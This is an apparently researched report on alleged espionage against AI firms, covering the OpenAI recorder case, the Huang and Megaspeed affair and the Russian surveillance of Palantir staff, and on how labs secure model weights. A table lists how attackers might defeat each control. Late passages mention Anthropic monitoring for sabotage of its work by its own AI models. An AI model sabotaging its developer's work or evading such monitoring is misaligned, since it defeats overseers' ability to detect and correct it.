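The release terms addressed the risk that a foreign government would cover Alfozan's bond. He was to pay $500,000 of it himself, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). If he fled, his friends would owe the money. No bond could prevent a foreign government from quietly repaying them all afterwards, so Tse also confined Alfozan to his home, ordered him to wear an ankle monitor and barred him from leaving northern California.

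### The recordings and the motion to jail him again

Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke the release. Federal law lets them ask the court that will try the case to review a magistrate judge's release order. According to the opinion in *United States v. Lam*, every federal appeals court that has settled the question requires the reviewing judge to consider release afresh, so Tse's change of mind would not bind that judge.

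Prosecutors argued that Alfozan had as little reason to stay as he'd had in October, and that his Saudi ties "create an incentive for him to abandon" the country, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. This was a strong point, because the job offer, the travel plans and the consulate's letter had not changed between October and November.

According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), prosecutors also described new evidence in the motion, including dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations dating up to September 2026. At least one involved representatives of a foreign government, and many covered matters that may include trade secrets. Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which they say Alfozan had sorted by date and content.

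No jury has heard the recordings, but if they are what prosecutors say they are, they greatly strengthen the interception charge. In October the government had a device with an unreadable memory card, and now it says it has recordings of speech. Alfozan might answer that he took part in some of the conversations, since federal law usually lets participants record. Prosecutors anticipated this argument, writing that the evidence "strongly suggests" he recorded many meetings that he did not attend.

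Someone who sorts transcripts by subject probably means to use them, but the sorting is much weaker evidence of whom he was recording for. He could have been preparing for a new job, a business of his own or a delivery to a government. The motion also describes WhatsApp contact with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry. This adds to the evidence that he knew Saudi officials, but doesn't show that they gave him instructions.

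| Offence not charged | The evidence prosecutors have described |
|---|---|
| Trade secret theft | Recordings that may contain secrets, and his business prospects as a possible motive |
| Economic espionage | The same recordings, and contacts with a royal about Saudi AI projects |
| Acting as an unregistered foreign agent | Contacts with the royal and with a Saudi ministry |

The motion can still be consistent with the admission that Rizk had quoted a week earlier. A person can possess a recording that contains a trade secret without having taken it for anyone's economic benefit, and prosecutors may have meant that they had found nothing new about his purpose. Or investigators may have found or examined some of the recordings after the admission.

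Alfozan's lawyer replied that he was fully complying with his release conditions and would not flee. Alfozan was free on bond going into the hearing, which was scheduled for 1 p.m. on 3 December. The judge had to decide only where Alfozan should await trial. KQED still called him an "alleged OpenAI spy" in its headline that morning, although Tse had said nine days earlier that the government had no spy story.

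### What the discovery says about OpenAI's security

OpenAI estimates that its staff found the recorder two days after it was placed. They may have been searching rooms for hidden devices, or someone may have happened to look behind the television. The November motion makes the quick discovery less impressive in either case, because if Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings, OpenAI failed to notice most of the recording while it was happening.

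Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room at OpenAI, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it. But a booking rule doesn't keep anyone out of an empty room, and the complaint implies that he got in at least twice. The cameras outside had filmed him nearby on ten days without preventing anything, because an employee walking down a corridor looks ordinary until someone has a reason to review the footage. Google's logs had similarly recorded Ding's uploads long before anyone checked them.

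The internal AI assistant may have been another weak point. According to the affidavit, Alfozan used it to learn where important meetings took place, though he had no need to know. Companies that limit employees' access to documents can weaken those limits by giving everyone an assistant that answers questions about the whole organisation. Fortune asked OpenAI whether his questions had alerted the company before it found the recorder, but OpenAI had not responded.

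File access controls also don't protect what people say aloud in a meeting room, such as what an unreleased model can do.

OpenAI responded better once it had found the device. It began working with the FBI within five days, which it had not done after the 2023 break-in, and the new camera filmed someone coming back to look behind the television.

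## Alleged targeting of people at Nvidia and Palantir

In late October 2026, The New York Times reported that American officials believed a Chinese intelligence asset had grown close to Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. About three weeks later, prosecutors announced the charges against Igor D'iu, the Russian accused of following Palantir employees. No court has yet tested either accusation.

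### How recruitment usually works

An intelligence officer usually starts by looking for someone with access to secrets, often on a networking site where engineers list their employers and projects. The officer then makes contact under a cover with an ordinary reason to write, such as recruiting for a job or finding a speaker for a university. The officer first pays well for harmless requests, then asks for slightly more each time. By the time the officer asks for something confidential, the target may have taken money for months and be afraid to tell their employer. Friendship or a love affair can also make a target feel obligated.

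A federal jury examined this method in the case of Yanjun Xu, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Xu wanted to know how GE Aviation made its jet engine fans from lightweight composites. In March 2017, one of the company's engineers in Ohio received an invitation to speak at a university in Nanjing. He went about two months later. His hosts paid his travel costs and a fee, and introduced him to Xu, who used a false name.

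GE Aviation was working with the FBI by January 2018, when Xu asked about the system's specifications and design process. With the company's agreement, the engineer sent him a two-page document marked as proprietary. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer and suggested meeting in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived for the meeting on 1 April 2018.

The jury convicted Xu in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade secret theft. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024. The Chinese government called the accusations a fabrication. Xu returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

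Prosecutors could connect Xu's conduct to the Chinese state because he worked for it, a connection they failed to make in Linwei Ding's case. Xu's trial also shows why such an approach is hard to recognise early. Universities often pay a visiting speaker's costs, so the invitation would have looked normal to most engineers. The request for a list of files was unusual, because no academic host needs one.

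Intelligence services can also recruit online at little cost. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an unregistered agent of China, set up a fake consulting company and advertised jobs. More than 400 people sent him their CVs. Yeo said that most were American military and government staff with security clearances, and he passed the promising CVs to a Chinese intelligence officer. He also used a networking site to find people who were short of money or unhappy at work, and paid some of them to write reports.

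Allied governments warned about recruitment through job sites in a bulletin of 3 June 2026. Applicants have trouble spotting a fake advertisement because real consultancies also pay specialists to talk about their industry. The difference may become clear only when the client asks for information that the specialist's employer has not made public.

### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia's chips. She is not related to Jensen Huang. According to ChinaTechNews's *'Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot'* (2026), a summary of the New York Times report, American officials put her under surveillance and concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset sending information to Beijing. The surveillance revealed her relationship with Jensen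 Huang. Officials briefed President Trump, who reportedly chose to do nothing.

An asset is someone who supplies information to an intelligence service, whether or not the service employs them. Durns cites reports that American agencies tracked Alice Huang's contact with an officer of the Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. If the agencies identified the officer correctly, contact lasting that long is unlikely to have been chance. But she may not have known whom she was dealing with, since officers use false identities, as Xu did. The contact alone also would not show that anyone in Beijing told her to begin the relationship.

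The officials' conclusion may be well founded, but the public can't examine the evidence behind it. On 5 November, three House committee chairmen called her a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). That wording refers to the press reports and doesn't confirm them. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated".

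Prosecutors had not charged Alice Huang with any crime when Jensen Huang testified to the Senate on 3 December. The lack of charges is weak evidence of whether the officials are right, because a trial could expose how the agencies watched her, and the law on unregistered foreign agents covers only people who act in the United States. Still, she faces a serious accusation and has no trial at which to answer it.

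In a letter to Nvidia's employees on 8 November, Jensen Huang wrote, "I was unfaithful to my wife" (Nvidia, *A Message to Our Company*). He also wrote that he supported an independent investigation of the national security concerns and would cooperate fully, according to the Chinese translation that 張 (2026) published in *「我對妻子不忠」 黃仁勳內部信全文曝光*. Huang admitted to an affair but not to a leak, although some coverage treated the two as one confession.

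Nvidia's board announced the investigation the same day. A committee of independent directors oversees it, and the board hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, to carry it out. The board also said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised Nvidia's secrets or national security. It made this statement as the investigation was starting, so it is not a finding of the investigation.

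Huang resigned within days. The board refused his offer to return, then changed its mind and reinstated him on 23 November. Huamani and Madhani (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that Trump had publicly called for Huang's reinstatement and told CNBC that his own intervention was "very important". Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump cited an assurance from the attorney general that officials had nothing to suggest Huang had broken the law and saw no security risk in his return.

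Trump's assurance covers Jensen Huang's conduct but does not address whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. Trump is not neutral, since he is close to Jensen Huang and his government takes a 25 percent share of certain Nvidia chip sales to China. Unlike his critics outside government, however, he has access to the intelligence.

### What Huang told Congress

House members questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. In his written testimony, the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had never given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information, that he had not believed she was a spy, and that the American government had never given him a defensive briefing about her. In such a briefing, officials warn people that a foreign service may be targeting them.

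All three claims could be true even if the officials are right about her. A capable asset would not appear to be one, and a chief executive can be useful to a foreign government without handing over documents. Huang had lobbied the Trump administration to relax its limits on chip sales to China. His impression of what the president would accept might interest Beijing more than many of Nvidia's technical files, and he might not have considered it sensitive.

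Officials could confirm or disprove his claim about the briefing, because they would have a record of giving one. If he is right, they told the president about the relationship but did not warn the man they thought China was targeting. They may have wanted to keep watching Alice Huang without alerting her. But that meant he kept seeing her, or at least could have, without knowing what they suspected.

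A foreign service can also use a hidden affair to blackmail someone.

### The separate question of Megaspeed's chips

Much of the Senate hearing concerned export controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said, "The main questions here are not about who Mr. Huang slept with" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security and of lying to justify chip sales to China.

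Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's chips in two years, and American authorities have investigated whether some advanced chips ended up in China, according to press reports that Delaney (2026) collected in *This billionaire CEO just admitted to cheating on his wife*. Megaspeed also provides cloud computing to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. This differs from shipping chips to China because the chips can stay in a data centre in another country while customers use them over the internet. Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, complained about both activities.

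Huang told the senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*. In his written statement, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them or would do so. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Huang was denying knowledge of diversion, so his statements would still be true if Megaspeed's chips had gone to China without Nvidia realising.

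Holt (2026) reported on 8 December, in *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips*, that the Department of Justice had since charged an executive who worked with Megaspeed with redirecting Nvidia chips to China. Holt also mentioned reports that Alice Huang was not the only Megaspeed executive in contact with Chinese intelligence. Even a conviction for redirecting chips would not establish that Huang was an asset.

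Chip smuggling and work for an intelligence service need separate evidence, because a company can smuggle chips purely for profit and an intelligence asset can work for a company that obeys every export rule. Investigators would use shipping records and the location of the machines to establish diversion, and a person's communications and instructions to establish work for an intelligence service. The two would be connected if Alice Huang had used the relationship to get Megaspeed more chips or less rigorous checks. Investigators would then need evidence about how Nvidia handled the sales, for example that an executive overruled the staff who check customers.

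### The Russian accused of following Palantir's employees

A grand jury indicted D'iu on charges of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, conspiring to do so, interstate stalking, and fraud involving identity documents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026). Prosecutors do not name the company in the indictment, but describe it as a large defence and technology business whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. Press reports identify it as Palantir.

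D'iu, 25, allegedly worked for handlers who recruited him through Telegram. He travelled from Turkey to Mexico in June 2026 and crossed illegally into the United States, according to court documents summarised by Miller in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*. The handlers then told him to buy laptops and phones.

They sent him to cafés near Palantir's office in Palo Alto to photograph employees' screens. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that they could control remotely, to collect data from any employees within range. Martin (2026) reported in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* that these assignments lasted from a few minutes to three hours. Once he allegedly left the laptop at a chosen spot in the middle of the night and retrieved it later.

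The handlers also sent D'iu profiles of employees, including an executive. The profiles listed their home addresses, relatives, careers and supposed strengths and weaknesses. One of his tasks was to pose as a food delivery driver and knock on doors to check who lived there. Investigators say all four addresses in the handlers' messages belonged to employees.

D'iu came to the attention of the police after he allegedly followed one employee's car for nearly 30 miles from the office towards San Francisco, making illegal turns and running a red light as she tried to lose him. She called 911 and found a patrol car. When the police traced D'iu through his rental car, he told them he had wanted to ask her on a date.

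He then changed his car and SIM card and left California on his handlers' orders, returning several weeks later. The FBI says it traced him partly through accounts in his own name, which contained searches for the company, its employees' home addresses and ways around border checkpoints. Agents also intercepted two packages of false identity documents from Kyrgyzstan: a forged California identity card, and a real American passport, stolen from a woman in New York, with his photograph added.

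D'iu pleaded not guilty to every charge on 24 November and remains in custody, according to court papers cited by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti in *Россиянин Дью не признал вину в суде в США* (2026). His next hearing is on 17 December. The Russian embassy has said it is following the case. The charges have not been proved at trial, and an indictment requires only that a grand jury find probable cause after hearing the prosecution's side.

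The evidence that D'iu followed employees appears strong. Prosecutors have his photographs of the screens, Palantir's security footage of his car, and a police report made on the day of the chase, before anyone had suggested espionage. The report describes the woman as emotionally distressed, which is relevant because a stalking charge depends partly on the effect on the victim.

The link to the Russian government is harder to judge. An FBI official said the Russian government had recruited, directed and paid D'iu. According to investigators, he told them his handlers had said he was working for "the Motherland" and that the company was helping Russia's enemies in Ukraine. But he was repeating what people had told him online, and they could have lied about who they were.

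The payments point to an organised operation but do not show who ran it. Couriers allegedly gave D'iu $15,000 in cash on three occasions. Before each meeting, he photographed the serial number of a dollar bill and sent it to his handlers so that the courier could check he was paying the right person. Martin notes that Britain's National Crime Agency has found Russian money launderers using the same system. Such a network could work for a government or for itself. To win on the foreign agent charge, prosecutors will have to show that the Russian state was behind the Telegram accounts.

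They have not said whether the operation collected any employee's data. RIA Novosti cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir lost no confidential information, and Palantir did not respond to Martin. None of the four charges is for theft. Prosecutor Craig Missakian said the alleged aim was to target and harass employees because their company had helped Ukraine. The addresses and family details would be more useful for that than for copying Palantir's software.

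D'iu's alleged handlers also worked very differently from Xu, who spent months gaining one engineer's trust and needed his cooperation. They used an expendable man against employees who had not agreed to help, so advice about suspicious job offers would not have protected the woman in the car. The FBI sees the use of such people as typical of Russian services, which increasingly rely on criminals and other "disposable agents".

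### Claims that spies seduce technology workers

The claim that foreign services use romance against technology workers became prominent in October 2025, when The Times of London published an article about it. One of its main sources was James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, which advises companies on China-related risks. He said he was getting many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from attractive young Chinese women, and that two women had tried to enter a conference in Virginia on the risks of investing in China. An unnamed former counterintelligence official believed that a Russian woman who had married an American colleague at an aerospace company was a spy.

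Mulvenon knows the subject well, but his examples are weak evidence. Fraudsters and salespeople send similar requests, often using someone else's photograph, and people try to get into business conferences for many reasons. His firm also sells advice about such threats. The marriage story would be more serious if true, but readers can't check it without a name, a charge or any account of what the woman took.

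David Slater, a civilian employee of the US Air Force, pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to disclose defence information through a dating site, where he had been writing to someone who claimed to be a woman in Ukraine. His case shows that an online romance can lead someone to disclose secrets, but not how often this happens to engineers in Silicon Valley.

On 2 December 2026, The New York Times published newer accounts, which IANS summarised. An engineer in Google's AI division said a woman had approached him at a gym in New York. She claimed to come from a small Californian town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He felt something was wrong and reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account.

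The engineer's account is better evidence of targeting than a LinkedIn request, because the woman seemed to know about his background and a security team looked into it. But the team's reasons for doing so are not public, and a second person's confirmation of his account doesn't establish who the woman was. The engineer spoke anonymously and did not describe losing any information.

A member of Google's security team also estimated that suspected cases had nearly doubled in a year. The estimate did not include the number of cases, so the rise could have been from five to ten or from 500 to 1,000. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all given their staff advice about such approaches during the year, and people report more strangers after reading a warning. The estimated increase may reflect a growing threat, more reporting, or both.

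In the defence industry, reports of suspicious contacts far outnumber identified incidents. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors with access to classified work, received more than 22,000 such reports in the 2025 fiscal year, down from about 32,000 in its previous report. Over the same period, the incidents it identified of foreigners seeking sensitive information or technology rose from more than 2,700 to about 2,900, equal to about 13 percent of the reports received in 2025. Most reports are not counted as incidents, even though the count includes every kind of approach and the reports come from people whose employers require them to watch for spies.

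Suspicion based on a stranger's looks or nationality would probably do worse. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who strike up a conversation with AI engineers is a spy, and that a rule of thumb flags nine in ten spies and one in twenty of everyone else. Among 1,000 such people, the rule would probably flag the one spy and about 50 innocent people. The numbers are invented, but whenever a rule flags far more innocent people than there are spies, most of the people it flags are innocent.

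Women from China and Russia would suffer much of the harm, whether they are strangers at industry events or colleagues or partners of people who work in AI. Durns writes that a 2017 Chinese law requires all Chinese citizens to help with spying when asked. Even if it does, the law isn't evidence that the government has asked a particular person, or that the person agreed. Treating it as evidence would make suspects of more than a billion people, including those who left China because they opposed its government.

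Vague suspicion can also make companies less safe. According to The New York Times, some firms have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. Such a rule would limit those men's careers, and it would not have applied to Jensen Huang, who is married. It also would not address approaches like the paid lecture that Xu used or the job advertisements that Yeo placed. Employees who expect ridicule or a lost promotion are more likely to hide a relationship that worries them, and a real spy could then threaten to expose it.

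## How AI companies now protect themselves

Anthropic has a written standard for protecting its model weights from theft. The standard covers most kinds of attacker, but since May 2025 it has not covered employees who secretly work for a foreign state. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made their own security commitments. None of the three companies appears to have claimed publicly that it could keep out a leading intelligence service.

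### What Anthropic's standard covers

Anthropic grades its protections by AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 it raised its newest model, Claude Opus 4, from the second level to the third, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls at this level, meant mainly to protect against "sophisticated non-state actors".

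Anthropic aims to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its model weights. The attackers it plans for include criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, its own employees, and state hackers who use the same broad techniques on many targets. The goal does not cover states that design a new attack specifically for Anthropic.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the standard, Anthropic also changed a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier wording had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it matters a great deal for espionage. The footnote now excludes employees like Ahmad Abouammo, who took money from a Saudi prince's aide while working at Twitter and needed no special skill to look up the accounts.

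The controls still hinder a spy who works at the company, because a spy needs the same approvals as any other employee. Anthropic doesn't promise that the controls would be enough to stop one.

The latest revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It keeps the 2025 protections and separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One of its industry recommendations is security at roughly RAND's fourth level, which is meant to stop standard operations by leading state services. This recommendation covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and models that could automate AI research.

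Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally. Earlier versions of the policy promised to pause development if adequate protections weren't ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It has made some commitments that apply only if competitors do the same.

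This argument works better for pausing than for security. A company that pauses gives its rivals time to catch up, but one that tightens its security gets some of the benefit itself, because rivals find it harder to catch up by stealing. Still, the strictest measures slow research, and a rival that skips them avoids the delay.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets out the company's next steps, as of 19 October. Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers keep adapting. Its broadest security goal is to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. It also thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but by its own dates the main security work could finish months after the models that most need protection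 arrive.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security controls for models that the company rates as highly capable in a dangerous field, such as biology or hacking. In November 2026, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said that the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that it invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states. She did not say how strong an attack OpenAI expects to withstand.

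Widmann was replying to a Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that staff had raised security concerns with its leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Their main example was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

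The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither the model weights nor critical details of the models. Both accounts can be true, but the reply is less reassuring about research methods than about weights, which nobody had said were in the repository. A thief could learn a lot about those methods from ordinary training code that OpenAI doesn't consider critical.

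In August 2026, before anyone found a recorder in OpenAI's conference room, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive there, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, one person told Reuters.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, uses RAND's scale to recommend a level of security for each dangerous capability. The highest recommendation is about the fourth level, for models that could fully automate AI research. Like Anthropic, Google wrote that the measures it adopts may depend on what other developers do. The framework mostly concerns future models, so outsiders can't learn much from it about how well Google protects its current ones.

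### The main measures and their limits

Most of the measures in this table come from a list of plans that Anthropic published in October 2024. The company described the list as non-binding and said that many of the measures were already in place.

| Measure | Whom it mainly hinders | How an attacker might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalisation | Insiders, and intruders using one employee's account | Target someone who works on the right project |
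| Two-person approval | A single insider | Recruit or deceive the second person |
| Hardware keys | Outsiders with a stolen password | Take over a computer after its user has logged in |
| Limits on outgoing data | Anyone copying weights over the network | Copy from many servers, or take a short document instead |
| Approved software only | Intruders who need to install their own tools | Misuse a program the company trusts |
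| Decoy weights | Anyone searching for files to steal | Learn beforehand which file is real |
| Room sweeps | Someone who hides a recorder | Hide it after the sweep, or attend the meeting |
| Background checks | Applicants with false identities | Recruit employees after they join |
| Monitoring of staff | Insiders who behave unusually | Take only what the job normally involves |

Two-person approval is the main defence against a lone insider. In Anthropic's plan, an engineer who needs the model weights gives a reason, confirms the request on a hardware authentication device, and waits for another employee to approve it. All access to the weights is temporary and covers only what the task requires. A colleague must also review any code before it goes into Anthropic's live systems, because an engineer could otherwise hide a command to copy the weights in a program that already has access to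 them.

Requiring a second person's approval works only if that person questions requests. Someone who approves dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them, and a spy who knows the work can write a convincing reason.

Limits on outgoing data help protect model weights because such large files take a long time to copy out. Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" when it introduced them in 2025. Such limits do almost nothing to protect research methods. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would delay the theft of a large weights file for months, but would let a one-megabyte research memo out in ten seconds. Protecting methods therefore depends much more on compartmentalisation.

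Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights in its systems. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the fake weights, so a single attempt is a strong sign of an intruder. Most other alarms are harder to interpret, because people download documents at odd hours for many innocent reasons.

The plan also included regular sweeps for listening devices. Sweepers can find a transmitting bug by its radio signal. A recorder that only saves to a memory card, like the one at OpenAI, gives off no such signal, so sweepers may have to search the room by hand, including behind the furniture.

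Large companies rely on software to monitor employees, because people can't read all the logs. Google has used a system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in employees' activity and document access, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). Google still failed to notice Linwei Ding's main uploads. Facade may not have covered the route he used, or it may have flagged him without anyone following up.

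Anthropic wants to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027. It would keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including its own AI models. AI can read far more than human reviewers, but it may still miss a patient thief whose actions all fit their job.

Companies have also restricted access within their offices. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter. Even Meta's senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Constantin was summarising a Financial Times article of 24 November, which relied partly on people familiar with the companies' plans.

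Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly. It gave investors a reason in a filing before its stock market listing, saying it had been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. Companies also list hypothetical risks in such filings, but Anthropic was describing something that had already happened, and it could face legal trouble if that were untrue. Some of those applicants may have wanted only a salary. Anthropic also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they joined, which vetting applicants cannot prevent.

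Travel rules are harder to find. Anthropic's 2024 list has none, although the experts RAND consulted recommended strict travel rules for companies that want to protect their methods at RAND's fourth security level. The publicly known advice to OpenAI's staff is more about commuting than foreign travel.

### Former intelligence officers and spy training

Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia 16. Reuters published these figures on 12 November, using data from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs, and *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) repeated them. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

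Revelio counted jobs by function, so the people headlines called "ex-spies" and "former spooks" may include former bank investigators. Part of the increase may also reflect the companies' rapid overall growth. Even so, Anthropic's hiring for these jobs more than doubled in a year, and so did OpenAI's, before the year was over.

Some senior appointees come from intelligence agencies. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council that year, whose members include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. Of the four, only Mahairas runs a security department. The others have advisory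 or oversight roles, and their appointments may have as much to do with the companies' relations with Washington as with preventing espionage.

Job advertisements describe some of the daily work. In May 2024 OpenAI was looking for an insider risk investigator, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). The job required three years' experience, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). By November 2026 OpenAI wanted a senior investigator with eight years' experience and an American security clearance, at a base salary of up to $500,000. The investigator would assemble evidence from logs, access records and interviews over several months, and work with the police if necessary. Anthropic was advertising for an engineer to track hacking groups that target AI companies, and for someone to conduct sensitive interviews with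 its own staff.

Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security consultancy, told Reuters that there were too few experienced people to meet demand. A shortage also helps him charge higher fees.

The Wall Street Journal reported on the training in mid-October, just after prosecutors announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan. Outlets in other countries soon repeated the story, including the German *Zeitung* (2026). According to The Korea Daily's summary, OpenAI's briefings describe how Russian agents sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, and later tried other women and then men. AI companies also tell staff to use laptop privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards so cleaners can't read them.

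The Korea Daily misspelled Alfozan's name and gave his age as 30 instead of 35, so its other small details may also be unreliable. It also wrote that Anthropic requires several employees to approve access to "core datasets", whereas Anthropic's documents apply this rule to model weights.

Whiteboards and laptop screens are easy to protect, and doing so also helps against ordinary thieves, but executives are harder to protect. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security officer raises concerns about a new acquaintance, the executive may be too emotionally involved to listen. He recommended giving other people in the company a way to intervene. Huxiu also reported that security teams can't overrule their bosses, which would make the people who know the most the hardest to protect.

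Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, the whole industry adopt controls that apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". These controls are meant to stop insiders from misusing the models, but they wouldn't prevent a chief executive from telling a friend about the company's plans.

### What the secrecy costs

The clearest drawback of tighter security is slower research. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Former employees told Reuters much the same about OpenAI's management. OpenAI disputes this, and it gave up a lot of speed when it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security, though it did so years after the first warnings.

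In early 2026 Anthropic started a project to find out what its work would be like on networks with no ordinary outside connection, which RAND requires at its fifth and strictest security level. By May it had postponed the first phase from that month to September so that staff could work on wider improvements. It also said it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026).

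In October Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype and was running real workloads in it to measure the loss in productivity. It had put the matching physical security aside in favour of other work, and it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. This is more progress than its doubts in May suggested, but Anthropic didn't say how much productivity it lost, which is what other companies would most want to know.

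Compartmentalisation also prevents useful conversations. A researcher who can't see a neighbouring team's results may repeat an experiment that failed last month, or miss the flaw that kept it from working. Still, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, reported that researchers saw the case as a reason to tighten control over what employees can access. A company can limit the harm to research by restricting access to a few valuable methods instead of everything.

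Trust between colleagues is hard to measure, but people behave differently if they think a colleague's friendly question might be an attempt to collect secrets, or that their own might look like one. Huxiu reported that some security advisers have proposed examining employees' finances and social contacts, and even giving them lie-detector tests. Federal law bars most private employers from using such tests, with narrow exceptions, and examiners often mistake nervousness for lying.

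Some of these measures fall harder on staff from abroad, even if a company applies the same rules to everyone. An engineer from Ohio can answer a question about foreign relatives or trips in a minute, but one from Shanghai or Riyadh may have to account for their whole family. OpenAI wants its senior investigator to hold a security clearance that normally goes only to American citizens. The people investigating foreign-born staff are therefore less likely to include anyone who can tell an ordinary family obligation from a suspicious contact.

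Close monitoring can also deter whistleblowers. Investigators use the same logs to look for a spy as for a journalist's source, and an employee collecting evidence of a safety problem may look much like one collecting secrets. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for sharing a document with outside researchers, after he had warned the board about weak security. Huxiu reported that OpenAI has since dismissed three more researchers after an investigation into leaks.

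Anthropic has a policy that bans retaliation against employees who report breaches of its safety rules. In February 2026, it expanded the policy with more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The policy helps employees who trust the company to handle a complaint. It is much less helpful to employees who want to go to a regulator or a newspaper, because they have to assume that the company could find out which files they opened.

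Besides guarding against foreign spies, Anthropic wants to monitor its systems to detect any sabotage of its work by its own AI models. This requires detailed records of what happens on those systems. The company could keep those records and still limit who may search them for a named employee, and for what reason.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy and marks the changes, so anyone can see that it narrowed the footnote in 2025. But outsiders can't check whether the controls work. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, is more than 100 pages long and has an appendix of about two pages on the security of model weights. The company reasonably removes details from its public documents to avoid helping attackers, but readers then have to trust it about what it leaves out.

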